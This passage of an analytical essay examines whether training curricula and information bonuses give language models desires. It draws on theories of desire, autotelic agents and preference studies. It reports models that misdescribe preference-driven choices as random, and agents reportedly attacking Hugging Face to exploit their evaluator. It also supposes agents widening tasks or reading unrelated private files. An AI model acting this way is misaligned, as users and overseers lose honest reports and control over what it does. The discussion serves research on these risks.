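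In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) describes a later version of the reward theory by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, in which an organism desires something if its reward system treats that thing as a reward when it arrives. Pober revises this so that the reward system must expect the thing to be rewarding.

These theories can have different implications for a model that developers train with a bonus for information and then deploy without it. Applying them requires deciding what counts as the model's reward system, because in language-model training a program outside the policy assigns the rewards. In the table, that program counts as part of the learner until training ends.

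| Stage | Action-based theory | Reward theory | Pober's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus is new, and the model seldom looks things up | No desire for information | Desire | No desire until the learner predicts the bonus |
| The model has learned to look things up, and the bonus continues | Desire | Desire | Desire, if the learner predicts the bonus |
| Training is over, and the habit remains | Desire | No desire | Desire only if the model itself still predicts a reward |

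On the action-based theory, the desire begins when the habit forms and can outlast the bonus, whereas on the reward theory it exists only while the bonus is in place. If the training program doesn't count as part of the learner, the model may never have the desire under the reward theory.

Pober's revision raises the question of whether a trained model contains anything that predicts reward. PPO uses a second network for this, but a deployed model doesn't need that network, and GRPO doesn't have one. The internal direction that Gilg and colleagues used to control a model's choices is a possible substitute. They interpret it as representing how favorable a task is to the model in its current context. That looks more like an expectation of value than a bare habit does, but it is not clear that the model is predicting a reward.

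The theories also disagree about curriculum training. A curriculum never treats encountering a half-solvable problem as a reward, so the model would have no desire for such problems on Schroeder's view, even if a side effect of training led it to choose them, whereas it could have one on the action-based theory. The action-based theory is more useful for predicting what a model will do, because an unnecessary search affects the user in the same way whether or not it satisfies a desire.

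Another question is whether the model is an agent at all. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which fits a model to examples of correct outputs, are not. Both kinds learn to give different outputs for different inputs, which meets criteria for agency proposed by the philosopher Fred Dretske. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output makes possible later. Butlin explains that the resulting systems use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. A search agent does this when it writes a query whose results help it write the next one.

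On Butlin's account, it matters where an episode begins and ends. In ordinary curriculum training, an episode begins after the program has picked the problem, so the model gets no practice at influencing which problem comes next. In a long task, the model may also decide what to work on during the episode.

### Choosing goals and inventing them

Some researchers design systems to set their own goals. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls such agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they also generate their own learning signals. An agent that can pursue many goals but gets them all from outside isn't autotelic.

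Gaven and colleagues built a language-model agent that goes part of the way toward seeking learnable problems. It acts in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick up objects and combine them to grow plants, then herbivores, then carnivores. About 80 percent of the goals are impossible because the scene lacks something necessary, and only 0.1 percent involve growing a carnivore. A module based on the same language model predicts the agent's chance of achieving each goal. The program favors goals where this prediction differs most, in either direction, from that of an earlier copy of the module, but it also picks some goals at random.

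With 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, this was the only method that reached at least 90 percent success in every category without expert groupings. Its predictions also worked for unfamiliar goals, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for one that used expert groupings. The average error was much higher for carnivores, at 0.30. The agent had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues caution against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

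The researchers call their Little-Zoo agent autotelic, but they supplied its goals, and the simulation determined whether it succeeded. They also trained separate sets of added weights for acting and for predicting, because this was more stable. The agent chooses its own goals if "agent" includes every component involved in selecting them. If it means only the policy that acts in Little-Zoo, the goal selection is a curriculum, and the policy may have learned no preference from it.

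| System | Source of the goals | What picks the next goal | What judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with an ordinary curriculum | Developers | A selection program | A checker |
| Agent of Gaven and colleagues | Researchers | A rule that uses predictions of the agent's success | The simulated world |
| Absolute Zero | The model, when asked to invent a task | The training program | Python |
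| Deployed model offered two tasks | A user or researcher | The model | The user, if anyone |
| Fully autotelic agent | The agent | The agent | The agent |

When a deployed model picks one of two tasks, it expresses a preference, but only between options someone else has chosen. Its preference has more influence when it also comes up with the options. Suppose 10 percent of the goals a model could work on are half-solvable, and its preference doubles the odds that it picks one. Half-solvable goals then make up about 18 percent of the goals it picks. If the preference also doubles the odds that the model thinks of such a goal, the share rises to about 31 percent.

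Once a model has picked a goal, it has to keep working toward it after interruptions, change its plan when something fails, and recognize when it has finished. A preference for half-solvable problems provides none of these abilities, but it could redirect a long-running agent that already has them, particularly if the agent breaks a vague assignment into goals of its own.

### Whether preferences change the quality of work

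If models work less carefully when they don't like a task, their preferences matter even when users make every choice. Researchers have tested a related question, whether models work harder when success would bring about something they prefer.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. The researchers then asked the models for donation advice in separate sessions, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The models almost always recommended the recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less. However, the researchers acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

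Preferences had a much weaker effect on performance. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to yes-or-no reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. On complex, multi-step tasks, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

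Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, compared the quality of what models wrote for outcomes they preferred more and less. They first had seven models choose between possible outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and used the choices to calculate each model's preferences. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. For each piece, the researchers used two prompts, one saying that winning would bring about an outcome the model ranked highly and the other naming an outcome it ranked low. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

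Other comparisons tested whether anything in the prompt could affect quality. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the first version in each row won.

| Difference between the prompts | Share won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Instruction to make an effort or no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
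| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

The models could clearly write better, because they did when asked directly. But promising an outcome they preferred, even saving 1,000 lives, made little or no difference. Larger differences in preference didn't produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these measurements do not detect desires that motivate models the way comparable preferences might motivate animals. They did not test the most advanced models.

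*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on the other side. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. In another, a user asked a model to choose randomly between two leisure activities. The choices of the GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models correlated with preferences the models had stated elsewhere, even when they had a clock they could use to choose randomly. The models mostly presented their choices as random.

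These experiments suggest that preferences affect choices and advice more than the quality of assigned work. But the evidence applies only indirectly to a preference for challenge, because the preferences concerned who or what would benefit. Someone who works no harder for a favorite charity may still do a boring job carelessly. Models wrote worse for harmful causes, which shows that an aversion can lower quality, but developers train models to resist harm and have no comparable reason to train them to resist boring work. A more direct test would assign models tedious and interesting tasks of equal difficulty, without letting them choose, and compare their error rates.

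### Dull work, wider tasks and unrequested information

Wang and colleagues found tedium aversion when models chose between tasks, so models seem most likely to neglect dull work when they manage their own time. Suppose an agent has 40 attempts to fix bugs from a long list. It fixes routine bugs 95 percent of the time and difficult ones half the time. If it works only on routine bugs, it fixes 38 on average. If it uses ten attempts on difficult bugs because it prefers them, it fixes 33.5. Fixing fewer bugs might be worthwhile if the difficult ones matter more, but that should be the agent's reason for choosing them.

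The random-choice experiment suggests a less visible form of neglect. A user might ask a model to check a random sample of invoices. If the model picked the ones that looked interesting and called the sample random, it would miss errors in ordinary invoices, and the user would have little reason to suspect it. This bias is hard to find in a single transcript because it shows up only across many choices. Instructions may help, but not reliably. In a grading task, Betley and colleagues found that asking for fair ratings removed one coding agent's bias but not another's.

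A preference for problems it solves about half the time could also lead a model to widen its task. A one-line correction almost always succeeds, so its learnability is close to zero. A redesign with 23 independent steps, each with a 97 percent chance of success, succeeds about half the time. A model drawn to learnable problems would therefore have a reason to turn the correction into the redesign, while a model that preferred success would keep the task small. Training that rewards only the requested result should discourage widening when the extra changes cause failures, but it might not if the tests ignore those changes.

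An information-seeking disposition would create different problems. An agent repairing a program might read private files unrelated to the fault, or send details of a user's project to a search engine. The repair could still be correct, so checking the repaired program wouldn't reveal what the agent had done. Limiting the agent's access to files and websites would reduce the harm, even if no one knew where the tendency came from.

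Instrumental information-seeking can be harmful too. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), reporting on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face as part of an effort to learn how to exploit the system evaluating them. Nothing links that apparent motive to a curriculum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to examine how training contributes to serious misbehavior by agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. That access would also let them check whether a bonus or a selection of problems contributed to the misbehavior.

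### Exploring without trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a result about the danger of exploration. It applies to agents with a very strong guarantee: in any environment that a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is. If the real environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1, anything that could happen to such an agent either does happen or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself.

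The proof depends on possibilities that the agent can never rule out. However often an action has failed, there is a possible environment in which trying it once more would bring maximal rewards forever. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this one, so it keeps trying every course of action that remains available. If one of these has at least a probability *ε* of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *n* tries is at most

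(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* equal to 0.01, that is about 37 percent after 100 tries and less than 1 percent after 500.

Language models have no such guarantee, and a mild tendency to look things up wouldn't make a model try everything forever. The result is better read as a warning against exploring just because an action might turn out well. An agent that weighs the expected gain from exploring against the expected loss can stop. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the second option already gives 1 and a 50 percent chance that it never will. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of trying again is at most about 0.46, which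 is below 0.5, so the agent does better to stop exploring.

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. Its safety depends on a mentor who avoids disastrous actions, and the proof applies to an idealized agent with far more computing power than any real one. Still, a coding agent does something similar when it asks what an unfamiliar command does before running it on a user's files.

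An information-seeking disposition could make a model safer as well as more useful if it led the model to ask when it was unsure. To do so, the model has to notice what it doesn't know. In Little-Zoo, a simple world, a small language model learned to estimate its chances on unfamiliar goals. A deployed model with that ability could warn a user that it will probably fail, or ask for a missing fact instead of guessing.

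Seeking information might help most in research. Scientists often have to choose experiments whose results are uncertain, and a model that always picked the safest task would learn little. Fixed weights also limit a model less here, because it can record its findings in papers, code and notes for use in later conversations. But a preference for problems it can solve about half the time would help little in choosing a research question, because a problem's pass rate doesn't indicate whether anyone needs the answer.
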